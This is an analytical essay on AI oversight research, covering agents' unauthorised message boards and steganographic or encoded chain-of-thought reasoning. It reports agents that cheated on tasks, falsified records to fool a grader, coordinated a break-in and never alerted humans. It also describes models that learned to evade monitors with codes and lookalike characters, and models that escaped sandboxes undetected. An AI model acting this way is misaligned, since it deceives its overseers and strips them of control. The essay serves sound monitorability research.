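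Within an hour, one agent had also suggested a way to cheat by getting flags without solving anything. Others worried that a grader would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained this way, although OpenAI's version of the test made no such check. By 10 July, most messages were about ways to fool this imagined grader. About 700 agents later joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly hoping to learn how the grader worked.

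In some of its training, OpenAI gives agents a permitted collaboration tool so that they can divide up a task. The company believes that the unauthorised messaging began when agents carried the habit of collaborating into settings where the tool was missing. If so, they didn't build a channel simply because they had never had one. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the company's report as saying that the messaging then "rose sharply" during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. OpenAI doesn't know how these agents would have behaved without the earlier training, and nobody has published a comparison.

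### A board that people could read but mostly didn't

PHASEONE10841's first message was `zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA`. The "zz" put it at the top of a list that the agents' usual tool sorted in reverse alphabetical order. In the rest, the agent identified itself and its task, reported that no other part of the program uses the faulty output, and asked for ideas. A person needs some knowledge of the task to work this out. Wijk and colleagues found many messages hard to interpret on their own, but other agents seemed to understand them at once. The researchers suggest that the agents shared context because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar problems.

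The files were harder to read than the messages. In the copy of the board that OpenAI made on 20 July, about 1.05 million of the 1.2 million entries were fragments of files. The agents had encoded the files as strings of letters and digits and split them up because folder names have a length limit. Wijk and colleagues identified 5,855 files and decoded 4,489 of them, most of which were compressed archives. Another 28 had the format of OpenSSL, an encryption program. Nearly all of this looks like a way to get around the length limit. An investigator can see that the files are there, so this isn't steganography.

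The agents' chains of thought were also readable. One agent called the board a "covert mailbox among agents" in reasoning that OpenAI had on record. Agents worked hard to falsify the record of their actions to fool the grader, but a search of the transcripts found none planning to doctor its reasoning for that purpose. Reasoning about how to escape human notice was rare and weak.

OpenAI nevertheless failed to stop them for weeks. In late May, one internal team saw agents using a message board. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to agents using the store this way, and advised that there was no need to stop the run. The leaders who dealt with the outage in July didn't know what the board was or why it mattered. OpenAI didn't connect its agents with the Hugging Face break-in until 20 July. The board was fairly legible to anyone who opened the store, but it was a hidden state channel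 for anyone who looked only at an agent's submitted answer.

The incident is strong evidence that capable agents will make a channel when they need information they don't have, but weak evidence of any pressure to hide its contents. As far as the agents could tell, writing plainly on the board had no drawback, and they mostly did so, shortening their messages to fit.

### What memory did the agents already have?

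The agents had places to write, though Wijk and colleagues describe no dedicated memory tool. Each agent had its own chain of thought, and most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. Each could also save files in its container, a sealed-off virtual computer. This should have been enough for information that one agent needed during one uninterrupted run.

Containers sometimes reset during the runs, which returned the agent's memory to an earlier state but left its messages on the board intact. After one reset, an agent noted in its reasoning that it saw messages it had written but couldn't remember sending. Agents seem to have responded by occasionally backing up their notes to the board. OpenAI likewise found that unauthorised communication during training often began when an agent left a note or file in an outside system, "usually as a form of external memory", and other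 agents then discovered it.

This part of the account fits the substitution view best, since the agents lacked storage that outlasted a reset and found some elsewhere. But the two origins OpenAI gives don't entirely match. The note of 12 May was a request to other agents for a file, not a reminder to the agent itself. Agents will leave notes in a shared place both to keep information for later and to get help, and a private memory is useful only for the first.

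### What would a permitted board have changed?

A lasting notes file for each agent would probably have removed the need for backups. It might also have prevented some of the early discoveries in training, if fewer agents had left reminders where others could find them. It would not have helped PHASEONE10841, which was looking for an idea it couldn't come up with alone.

A permitted board that all the agents shared would have served that purpose. There is some reason to think they would have used it, because they tended to use whichever channel was most convenient. In July, other agents had begun exchanging messages by a different method about five hours before the main board started, but the main board soon overtook it. OpenAI estimates that at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication through the package store took place on the main board, though a few agents still passed files through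 outside services. If a good permitted board would have attracted agents in the same way, OpenAI could have watched one known place instead of discovering several. But all of these channels were equally forbidden and none was under visible scrutiny, so we can't infer from this how agents choose between a channel they know people are watching and one they think is private.

Permitting a shared board would also have had drawbacks. OpenAI wanted to measure what an agent could do by itself, and a board would have spoiled that measurement. It would also have let agents work together on cheating from the first day. Wijk and colleagues believe that the group reached several milestones that no single agent of similar ability could have, often because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. A permitted board would have given them the same advantage, and it might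 have made more of their coordination visible in time, but only if someone was reading it.

If OpenAI is right about where the habit came from, offering a collaboration tool in some training runs may have taught the agents to look for other agents in runs without one. Permitted channels could then reduce improvised ones in the runs that have the tool but encourage them in the runs that don't. An experiment that looked only at runs with the tool would miss the second effect.

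Neither kind of memory would have made the impossible tasks possible or shown the agents how OpenAI was grading them. A way to report a broken task to a person might have helped more. Wijk and colleagues found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human to the hacking or cheating, but the agent didn't do so in any of them. Some of these agents reasoned that reporting wasn't their job, and others that there was nobody to tell.

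## Do models reason in the open when they have somewhere to write?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face mostly reasoned in plain English, even about things their developer would have stopped. Perhaps nothing had pushed them to do otherwise. A firmer reason may be the limit mentioned earlier, that a transformer has to pass any long enough calculation through its text. If so, a monitor that reads the text should see signs of any plan that takes many steps to work out.

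### Why long calculations need text

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each token normally passes through them once. Hashim (2026) explains in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that researchers use the word "depth" for how far a model can think in one pass. Suppose a calculation has twenty steps, each of which needs the result of the one before, and the layers have room for only eight. The necessity argument is that the model then has to write down something about the eighth result, so that the calculation can continue from the first layer at a later token.

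*Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) uses a shell game as a test case. A ball starts under the first of five cups, which can be moved in two ways. A shift moves every cup one place along, with the last cup going to the front. A double swap switches the first two cups with each other and the last two with each other. The order matters, because a shift followed by a double swap returns the ball to first place, while a double swap followed by a shift leaves it in third.

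A lamp with a list of instructions to flip the switch or leave it alone is a simpler case. Whether the lamp ends up on depends only on whether the number of flips is odd, so a model can look at the whole list at once and count. Mathematicians know similar but more complicated shortcuts for four cups or fewer. Assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory, there are no such shortcuts for five or more cups, so for any given transformer, some lists of moves are too long to follow without writing anything down.

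The theory guarantees that a limit exists, but the limit could be a long way off. A network could combine neighbouring moves in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, covering 1,024 moves in ten rounds. So the theory doesn't show that any real model reaches the limit after ten or a hundred moves.

In practice, models can need written reasoning much sooner than the theory requires. A transformer could in theory solve the lamp problem for any number of instructions without writing anything down. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 solved it in 45 of 50 cases with ten instructions, but with 24 instructions it was right 46% of the time, no better than chance.

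*When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* by Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) was an early test of the necessity argument, and its title gives the result. Julian Schulz, who also wrote the *Roadmap*, would like to draw the stronger conclusion that if a dangerous plan takes many steps to work out and no trace of it appears in the text, the model hasn't worked it out. This would be very useful to a safety team, but the necessity argument implies only that the model must write something, and a reader might not be able to follow it.

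### Hiding a message and hiding a calculation

Schulz and colleagues set out to measure how big that gap is. They compared three abilities that people often run together:

- **Passing a hidden message.** The model receives a list of numbers and records them inside an ordinary-looking answer to an unrelated question.
- **Reasoning in unreadable text.** The model works the numbers out for itself, step by step, and writes them in a code that makes no attempt to look innocent.
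- **Reasoning inside innocent-looking text.** The model works the numbers out while recording them in an ordinary-looking answer, and uses each recorded number to get the next. Schulz and colleagues call this steganographic reasoning, and nobody has yet observed it in a production model.

The researchers switched off the models' normal reasoning, so that the only place to write was the answer itself. Models have limited control over what appears in their chain of thought, so a failure there might have come from poor control rather than difficulty with hiding. The unrelated question might be a real user's query to a chatbot or a short maths problem. The codes mostly used features such as formatting that don't change the text's meaning. At the end, the model gave its solution to the hidden problem on a separate line. The researchers removed that line before GPT-5-mini, acting as the monitor,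 read the rest and scored it from 1 to 10 for whether anything in it seemed to be there for some other purpose.

A correct solution on the last line proves little by itself, because the model may have solved the problem internally and then added a matching code. Schulz and colleagues therefore measured how well each model did without written reasoning. Only an improvement on that baseline would suggest that the hidden text helped.

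The first tests used prompting alone, giving eight models a description of each code and two worked examples. Several models could pass hidden messages accurately without making the monitor suspicious. Almost none could reason that way, because the text looked odd whenever the hidden values were accurate. On the five-cup problem with ten moves, no model's hidden reasoning beat its own baseline. Even with unreadable text and no disguise, only GPT-5.5 improved.

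When the models made errors, they recorded the first few values correctly and then guessed. Schulz and colleagues think the models had worked out those first values internally and copied them into the code, which is just message-passing. To go further, the models would have had to read the code back and continue from it.

Next came reinforcement learning on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, with the lamp problem as the hidden task. The reward was

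R = 0.1·f + a·d, with d = 1 − 0.9·(s − 1)/9,

where f is 1 for a well-formed answer, a is the share of hidden values that a decoder could recover, and s is the monitor's suspicion score. A perfect code that the monitor rated 10 thus earned about a tenth of what it would have earned with a rating of 1, apart from the small bonus for form. (Unreadable reasoning needed no disguise, so the researchers dropped or relaxed the monitor's penalty there.) In one set of runs the researchers supplied the code, and in another the model designed its own.

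| What the model had to do | Code supplied, five instructions | Code designed by the model, ten instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Pass a hidden message | Nearly 100% within about 100 training steps | 99% within 140 steps |
| Reason in unreadable text | Nearly 100% almost at once | 98% within 100 steps |
| Reason inside innocent-looking text | 69% after 760 steps | 54–59% from step 100 to step 280 |

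Qwen's 69% is a weak score because guessing gives 50%. A model that got the first two values right and guessed the other three would average 70%. Qwen did something close to this, always getting the first value right and performing near chance from the third onwards. The penalty for looking suspicious can't explain the failure, because message-passing succeeded under the same penalty.

Schulz and colleagues also trained six models directly on worked examples, in case Qwen had simply never stumbled on the right behaviour. Several did learn to reason in hiding, but this took them between 2.4 and 20 times as much training as learning to pass messages. On a running-sum problem, Qwen needed 10,200 steps to learn to reason in hiding and 500 to learn to pass messages. It didn't get a complete sequence right until step 4,300, and its accuracy was still below 10% at about step 9,500, but it passed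 90% within roughly the next 900 steps. The result is reassuring overall, but the sudden improvement is worrying because a developer who tested for the ability at step 9,000 would have found almost no sign of it.

The combination is much harder than its parts, and Schulz and colleagues suggest this is because the model has to do too much in one pass through its layers. It has to read the last hidden value, compute the next one, encode it, and write a sensible word about something else. Each of the easier tasks leaves out part of this. They didn't test the explanation, but it fits the exception they found, described below.

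The earlier evidence that prompted models could do this is weak. In *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs*, Zolkowski, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues (2025) ran the north-and-south test described above. GPT-4.5 scored 75.6% when told to hide its reasoning in the openings of sentences and 72.1% without that instruction, and they read this as an early sign of encoded reasoning. But the instructions for the code also explained the hidden task more fully than the baseline prompt did. OpenAI has retired GPT-4.5, so Schulz and colleagues repeated the test on seven models of similar ability. Restating the task without mentioning a code raised accuracy by 3.6 to 8.3 points in six of them.

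Two models still gained a few points beyond that. When the researchers tried to decode the sentence openings, they recovered the hidden directions no better than chance, so the code didn't cause the gain. Schulz and colleagues also ruled out the extra thinking time that comes with writing a longer answer, at least where the gain was largest, and they don't have another explanation.

Long calculations are hard to disguise, which supports the hope that a model with a scratchpad will do them in the open. But much of what an agent carries forward in memory is facts it already knows, such as a file size limit or a customer's name. Hiding a known fact only takes message-passing, which models learned quickly, and they learned to reason in unreadable text even faster. The difficulty of hiding therefore protects readers from long calculations hidden in innocent-looking text, but gives hardly any protection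 against gibberish.

Zolkowski and colleagues also found that monitoring the scratchpad matters. Under standard conditions, the models they tested couldn't pass even short hidden messages without the monitor noticing. They could with extra help, such as an unmonitored scratchpad and a chance to agree on a code beforehand. In that case, more room to write made hiding easier, as the added-capacity view predicts, although the researchers had explicitly asked the models to hide messages.

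### A task that suited hiding

The exception was the knapsack problem, in which the model is given a list of items with weights and values and must find the most valuable set that a bag can hold. The researchers told it to try a series of random packings and keep the best. Because the packings are supposed to be random, the choices in each one can carry information without making the answer worse or stranger.

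Using this puzzle as cover, GPT-5.5 tracked the lamp through 24 instructions and gave the right final state 92% of the time, compared with 46% when it wrote no reasoning. It did this from a prompt with examples and no special training, and was the only one of nine models that could. With reinforcement learning, the small Qwen model that had stuck at 69% went from chance to 100% encoding accuracy in about twenty steps.

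In the version of this experiment closest to ordinary training, Schulz and colleagues stopped rewarding the hidden values and rewarded only the final answer, with the reward still reduced by the monitor's suspicion. The small model learned nothing in 40 steps. A much larger one, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, reached 100% by step 30, and its hidden values became perfectly accurate even though they were not rewarded. It had learned to get the answer right by keeping a hidden record. Its text was more conspicuous than the small model's had been, with an average suspicion score of 5.2, but the score was still falling when training stopped.

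This weakens the objection that training would never find a hidden option, since rewarding results alone was enough for the model to find one. But the prompt described the code, so the model only had to discover that using it increased its reward. In A Ray's 2022 story, the code itself has to arise by chance.

Programming agents constantly make arbitrary choices, such as what to name a variable, which of two independent files to edit first, and which examples to use in a test. Schulz and colleagues think monitors should pay particular attention to these choices. They also acknowledge that they used their strongest training methods only on small and mid-sized models, and that in each setting the more capable model was the one that learned to hide its reasoning.

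None of these experiments let the model reason openly. Its normal reasoning was off, and the monitor would have penalized it for writing the lamp's state in plain words. In the cost model's terms, the experiments measure c_H, which depends greatly on the cover. They don't measure how often a model that can hide its reasoning would do so if it also had a good scratchpad.

### The need to write is shrinking

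The necessity argument applies only to calculations that are too long for a model to do without writing, and newer models can do much longer ones without it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published its latest findings in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The figures here come from a Chinese news report on those findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing any working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best model tested before it managed problems that would take the same student about six minutes.

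That is a large jump, but student minutes don't translate directly into steps of reasoning. A student may spend half an hour looking for a trick that a model recognises immediately, and the solution itself may be short. So the jump doesn't necessarily mean that Astra can follow a chain of dependent steps nearly seven times as long. Adding more and more moves to the five-cup problem would measure that more directly. The practical effect for a monitor is similar either way, because Astra can now do forty minutes' worth of a person's thinking without writing any of it down.

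In May 2026, AISI interviewed 25 experts for *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* and described how oversight was likely to erode. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

Part of the cause seems to be pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Researchers measure how well a model predicts text with perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between, so lower is better. Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that models with lower perplexity reason better without a chain of thought. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*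 (2026), draganover collected further evidence of a strong correlation and urged all the leading laboratories to publish their own evidence.

A plausible reason is that people leave out most of their reasoning when they write. To predict the next line of a textbook proof, or the number after an equals sign, a model has to work out the missing steps internally, without a scratchpad. If this is right, a scratchpad that a developer adds later comes too late to stop the model from learning to reason internally, and is only another way to do the same work. Developers are unlikely to give up lower perplexity, since it also makes models more capable in general.

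Wang and colleagues found that some changes to a model's design also improve its reasoning without text. The best-known candidate is the looped transformer, which sends each token through the same layers several times before producing anything. In the earlier example, a model with room for eight dependent steps could fit 32 by looping four times, so the twenty-step calculation would no longer need any text. The Information, a technology news site, reported in September 2026 that Astra's design had changed in a way that might make its reasoning harder to monitor. draganover describes Astra as reportedly a looped transformer.

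According to *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026), OpenAI disputes the report. The company accepts that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, but says this was unintended.

Whatever the truth about Astra, the necessity argument depends on an engineering decision that a company could reverse. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, recognises this in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026). The brief recommends that, other things being equal, developers prefer designs that need written reasoning for long calculations until tools for reading a model's internal numbers can offer similar insight. That condition may well not hold if a looped model turns out to be more capable at the same cost.

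### Choosing what to write

A model that no longer needs to write something down might still do so out of habit. Whether it leaves that out then depends on how well it can control what it writes. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that reasoning models mostly failed to follow rules about what their chain of thought could contain. Larger models did somewhat better, but longer reasoning and more training after pretraining made control worse.

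By December, AISI had found that recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, though they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words, 凤凰网科技 reports. AISI had told the models to leave the content out, and gave no figures for how often this happens in ordinary use. Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its reasoning. This appears to conflict with OpenAI's result in March, and suggests that the kind of training matters more than the amount.

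OpenAI has also found that agents write noticeably less reasoning when they learn that a monitor is watching. If they can still do their tasks, some of the reasoning they usually write must be unnecessary. They may write less to avoid being caught, or they may treat the mention of a monitor as a cue to be formal and brief. Either way, a model that writes a long and candid chain of thought in ordinary use may not do so when it knows it is being monitored.

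AISI asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, but it still refused to try in 64% of runs, and the 45% excludes those refusals. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

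OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors do better in practical settings when they can read the chain of thought than when they see only actions, and that longer chains of thought are usually easier to monitor. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* concludes from the same research that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one and be easier to read. A developer could therefore restore some of the need to write by using a weaker model and letting it reason for longer. That would cost more to run, and it works only for tasks the smaller model can do.

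### What a scratchpad changes

Another experiment by Schulz and colleagues gives the most direct evidence on how models divide work between the text and their own layers. They altered one value in the hidden record that each model had learned to keep, then let the model continue. The model should carry the mistake forward if it relies on the record, and return to the correct values if it does the sums internally.

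Qwen, trained on worked examples of a running sum over nine numbers, recomputed the first three or four steps even though the results were already in its own text, and relied on the text only for later steps. When a false value was in the first position, only 2.5% of the later values followed it. The share rose to 8% for the second position, 19% for the third and 45% for the fourth, and was between 80% and 95% from the fifth onwards.

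Other models divided the work differently. Nemotron-3-Super, which had the same training, mostly recomputed, while a model called Inkling-Small mostly read its record. These records were also in code, and a model might trust plain notes sooner because they are easier to read. But the result fits the necessity argument well, and it suggests that the two views are each right about a different range. Within the model's internal reach, written notes came on top of computation that carried on regardless, as the added-capacity view holds. Beyond that reach, the model needs text of some kind, and an open scratchpad makes plain writing much the easiest kind to produce, which is the substitution view's claim. (A model can also keep intermediate results in its KV cache, a separate problem that a later section takes up.)

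Without a place to reason openly, though, most of the models did a few steps internally and then got the rest wrong, rather than hiding a calculation in their answers. For these models, a scratchpad would displace less hidden reasoning than one might have feared. It would mainly help them solve problems they had been failing, with reasoning that people can read.

Misbehavior is harder for a monitor to catch when it takes only a few steps. An agent moving a copy of a model to an outside server over several days, while adapting to whatever goes wrong, would probably have to write about it somewhere, because the task takes many dependent steps. Deciding to leave one failed test out of a report takes very few, so an agent with an excellent scratchpad could use it for every stage of the programming and still make that decision without writing it down.

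## What happens when the readable text is graded?

A developer who finds a model writing that it will fake a test result can lower the model's reward whenever such a sentence appears. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in 2025. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* reports that their model stopped mentioning the cheating but kept doing it. That result alone doesn't show whether the model had left the reasoning out of its text or encoded it there.

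### Cheating without saying so

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced a model with this fault so they could try to repair it. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on short programming exercises. The model could see only some of the tests for its code. It could pass these by writing code that just returned the numbers they checked for, but such code failed the hidden tests, and the researchers counted this as cheating. Training rewarded the model for passing the visible tests and for avoiding detection by a monitor that read only its chain of thought.

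Anwar and colleagues chose this checkpoint because the model cheated often there and hid it well, so their figures show how badly a graded chain of thought can fail rather than what usually happens. The model cheated in 86.3% of its answers, and the monitor caught 1.4% of the cheats. The monitor also flagged 2.9% of the answers that weren't cheats, so a flag was, if anything, weak evidence that an answer was honest.

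These figures are not evidence that the model wrote its reasoning in a code, because returning the number a test expects is simple enough to do without written reasoning. The same doubt applies to OpenAI's experiment. Schulz and colleagues point out that nobody showed that the model used the suppressed reasoning to compute anything.

Anwar and colleagues then tried to undo the damage with a different reward. For each exercise x, they sampled several attempts, each with a chain of thought z and an answer o, and gave attempt i the reward

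(1/|oᵢ|) · [log p(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log meanₖ p(oᵢ | x, zₖ)],

where |oᵢ| is the length of the answer and the mean runs over all the chains of thought for that exercise. This measures how much likelier the answer is after its own reasoning than after the average reasoning in the group. Suppose there are two attempts, and an answer has probability 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after the other. The average is 0.5, and the term in brackets is log(0.8/0.5), or about 0.47. Bland reasoning that could equally well lead to honest code or to a cheat would score zero.

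The model could earn this reward with a private code as easily as with plain English, since both can reveal which answer will follow. The researchers therefore also limited how much the model could change the answers it gives after a particular chain of thought, which discourages it from giving old words new meanings.

| Training | Answers that cheat | Answers that pass hidden tests | Cheats caught | Other answers flagged |
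|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against the monitor | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Then the new reward alone | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Then the new reward with the limit | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

With the limit in place, undetected cheats fell from about 85% of all answers to about 17%. Most of that drop came from the model cheating less. It only sometimes became more open about cheating, as cheats that the monitor caught rose from about 1% of answers to 10%. Both the damage and the partial repair came from changing what training rewarded, and neither depended on how much space the model had for reasoning.

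The same paper also tested a length penalty, which seems to do much less damage. After 200 training steps under that penalty, the reasoning of a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, fell from 3.79 to 3.48 on a four-point scale for completeness and readability. The comparison is rough because the two results come from different models and measures. But a milder effect would make sense, since training on a monitor's verdict pushes the model to remove exactly the sentences the monitor needs, whereas under a length penalty it can remove whatever is easiest to cut.

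### Penalising words the model needs

To find out whether a model will encode its reasoning, researchers have to penalise something it can't easily do without. Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues did this with a simple monitor that searched the chain of thought for forbidden strings of characters. The model earned a reward for the right answer and lost some of it for each forbidden string. No prompt suggested that it should hide anything.

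In the first task, a three-billion-parameter Qwen model multiplied large numbers, which it could do only by breaking the problem into steps. When the researchers banned the asterisk, the model wrote "times" instead. When they banned "times" and several other strings, it switched to `\cdot`, the typesetting command for a multiplication dot. Finally, they banned about 70 synonyms that a chatbot had listed for them, and the model used a Unicode character that looks almost exactly like an asterisk but has a different character code.

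*Can LLMs learn Steganographic Reasoning via RL?*, an informal write-up of the same work, adds a logic puzzle about imaginary creatures called tumpuses. When that word was banned, the model wrote "tumpsus" instead. Anyone could easily follow these chains of thought, which got past only a program that compares characters. They are therefore weak evidence of encoding, though they do show that a model readily finds the closest permitted substitute.

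The coin task, which has the same structure as the lamp problem, produced something closer to a code. Each problem gave the side a coin started on and a series of clues such as "the coin landed on a different side to previous", and the model had to name the final side. The researchers banned "Heads" and "Tails", then "Head" and "Tail", and finally the single letters H and T. In one run the model came to write R for heads and L for tails, and other runs produced pairs such as P and D. These letters have no obvious connection to the words they replaced.

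The published reward explains the attraction. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one in the right format earned 0.1. The penalty was

1 − e^(−0.075n),

where n is a weighted count of forbidden strings, with each H or T counting as 0.8. For a problem with six flips, a bare record in H and T costs about 0.3, which leaves 0.7 for a correct answer. A model that kept no record and guessed would average 0.55. Writing R and L brings in the full 1. The coded record takes no more space than the plain one and is worth more only because of the penalty, which is the situation in the third row of the cost model's table.

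### Did the letters do any work?

A model might write R and L without using them, while tracking the coin internally. To check, Skaf and colleagues wrote the start of the model's chain of thought, including the first entry, on 320 problems and let the model continue.

| Start of the chain of thought | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing supplied | 98% |
| "- Flip 1:" | 98% |
| "- Flip 1: R" | 56% |
| "- Flip 1: L" | 55% |

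A supplied R is true in roughly half of the problems. If the model had ignored its own letters, accuracy would have stayed at 98%. The results were instead very close to what we would expect if it believed them completely, with about half the problems right and the error carried through the rest. According to the write-up, a supplied S, which in this run seemed to mean "same side as before", also brought accuracy down to 50%. This is good evidence that the model read its code back and depended on it.

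### From banned names to other names

The third task used short stories in which characters move objects and tell each other things, followed by questions about who knows what. The model lost reward each time its chain of thought used certain characters' names. The researchers then tested the model on stories with names that did not appear in training, to see whether it would avoid those too.

The model used names less often for both groups, and it began using stand-ins for both almost as soon as the penalties began. The stand-ins included nicknames, initials, unusual capitals, Chinese characters and neutral nouns, and the model sometimes called a character "Raz". Accuracy dropped when names had nearly vanished and recovered as the stand-ins spread, which suggests that the stand-ins were useful. A developer who penalises a few words may therefore teach a model to avoid a whole category, including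 words that nobody thought to penalise.

The evidence that this code worked well is limited. The test with supplied letters covered only the coin task, so for names we have to rely on the recovery in accuracy instead. Some of the published samples also look more like confusion than a code. In one, the model decided that "Sharon" in the question must be a typing error for "Samuel", and reasoned about Samuel from then on. The experiment clearly shows that avoidance spreads to new names, but it is weaker evidence that the model could still keep track of who was who.

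An accident in an early version shows where the substitutes can come from. The prompt asked for the final answer in lower case, and the model started writing characters' names in lower case too, which got them past the monitor. Reinforcement learning had selected a habit the model already had for an unrelated reason. The researchers removed the instruction.

### Is this steganography?

Skaf and colleagues call reasoning steganographic if a given monitor can't detect it and the model needs the specific words. By that standard, a misspelled "tumpus" could qualify against a monitor that only matches strings. Karpov's objection that this is only a cipher applies to most of these examples. Schulz and colleagues likewise class the result as encoded reasoning, and add that the text stays legible and isn't disguised as text about something else. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography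 With Applications to LLM Monitoring* calls the result only "early signs of concealed reasoning".

A commenter on the informal write-up raised a more specific doubt about some runs in which the model wrote S and D. Those letters might stand for "same" and "different". If so, the model was abbreviating the clues and working out the coin's position some other way, rather than using the letters as a code for heads and tails. The commenter thought that the same model, used as a monitor, might have detected this. The doubt doesn't apply to the run with R and L, which is the one the researchers tested.

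The distinction between a cipher and steganography matters a little less for a notes file than for a chain of thought. Someone with the coin problem in front of them could soon work out what "Flip 3: R" means, but someone who opens the file a month later and finds only a column of R's and L's might not, so the file is no longer legible memory.

### Most attempts to produce a code failed

The researchers had trouble getting even this result. With their final settings, the model learned to evade the monitor while solving the coin task in only one of three runs. They had chosen those settings to make this easier to learn. The penalties began only after the model had learned the task and were introduced in stages, and another term in the training kept the model's choices varied. A few quick trials with a model more than twice the size gave much the same results.

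The other runs seem to have been held up because the model seldom came across a code by chance, although it could use one well. Training could stall for a long time on records like "Flip 1: H, Flip 2: T", even though changing a single letter would have raised the reward. When the researchers told the model to say "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails, it learned quickly every time. Adding coded solutions to the training data also sped up learning, and adding more sped it up further.

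*Training Qwen-1.5B with a CoT legibility penalty* describes a broader attempt that failed completely. The experiment rewarded a very small Qwen model for solving mathematics problems with reasoning that didn't look like mathematics or English. Claude 3.5 Haiku rated each chain of thought for illegibility from 0 to 1. The reasoning didn't have to look innocent, and the prompt told the model that its reasoning could be weird. Training ran for up to 4,000 steps and about a billion tokens.

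The model first got around the rater by writing a long stretch of gibberish and then solving the problem in plain English underneath. This stopped working when a second version of the rater had to pick out the lines that looked most like ordinary mathematics and judge those. After that, the model never produced reasoning that was both unreadable and useful.

Where training got stuck depended on how the rewards for illegibility and correctness were combined. In one run, the reward for a properly formatted answer was 0.5 + i(1 + c), where i is illegibility and c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. In another, the reward was (0.5 + i)c.

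| Attempt | First formula | Second formula |
|---|---|---|
| Fully readable, correct | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Complete gibberish, wrong | 1.5 | 0 |
| Complete gibberish, correct | 2.5 | 1.5 |

Under the first formula, gibberish with a wrong answer scores higher than plain reasoning with a right one, and the model ended up writing useless gibberish. Under the second, a wrong answer gets no reward, and the model kept its reasoning readable. Gibberish that led to a right answer would have scored highest under both formulas, but the model would have had to invent a whole language for mathematics to write it.

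The author warns that the model was weak and the training small, and a commenter guessed that it was between ten and a thousand times too small to learn such a skill. The much larger Qwen model in Schulz and colleagues' experiments did learn to use its own unreadable code, but its prompt asked for one. It also needed the code only for the lamp problem, and general mathematics needs a far richer one.

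### Would a real developer's grading do the same?

Some companies penalise specific words when they train models. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a version of a language model that was supposed to answer directly but kept thinking aloud in its answers. Its developers reduced the reward for correct answers according to how many words such as "wait", "actually" and "hmm" they contained. They did not apply this penalty to the model's separate reasoning mode. Mathematics answers averaged 7.3 of these words in a run without the penalty and 0.6 in the production model. The rate per thousand characters fell less, from 0.75 to 0.21, so the answers must also have become much shorter. Counting these words can't show whether the model was still second-guessing itself in other words.

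Large companies have also graded reasoning by mistake. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed the chain of thought to the reward in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI found a similar error in several of its models. In GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts.

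OpenAI investigated and concluded that its error had probably done little harm. The models' scores on OpenAI's monitorability test stayed about the same through the affected training, and when the company retrained GPT-5.4 Instant without the error, its score did not change. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees, and says the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern its author would otherwise have had.

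The remaining worry is rare content. Suppose a model mentions a wish for power in one in a thousand of the affected attempts, and the grader marks it down only then. That would be about 15 in every million attempts overall (the review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake). A general test of monitorability would barely detect the change, yet the model could learn never to mention the wish again. The review's author puts the chance that anything like this happened at perhaps 3%. But the largest companies do so much reinforcement learning that even a tiny fraction of it may exceed an entire typical academic experiment. The failure of small models to discover a code is also only modest comfort, because a run with vastly more attempts is more likely to find one by chance.

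Redwood Research expects grading the readable text mostly to affect a model's tendency to write down thoughts it doesn't need to, and to do much less to improve its ability to think without showing it. That fits the coding experiments, where the admission was optional. The coin task was different because the model needed the record.

### What a larger notebook would change

The substitution view looks wrong for content that training penalises. The model in the coin task encoded its record of six flips even though it could write up to 512 tokens and such a record takes a few dozen. None of these experiments compared a small scratchpad with a large one, but the penalty counted forbidden strings wherever they appeared, so a longer plain record would have lost more reward.

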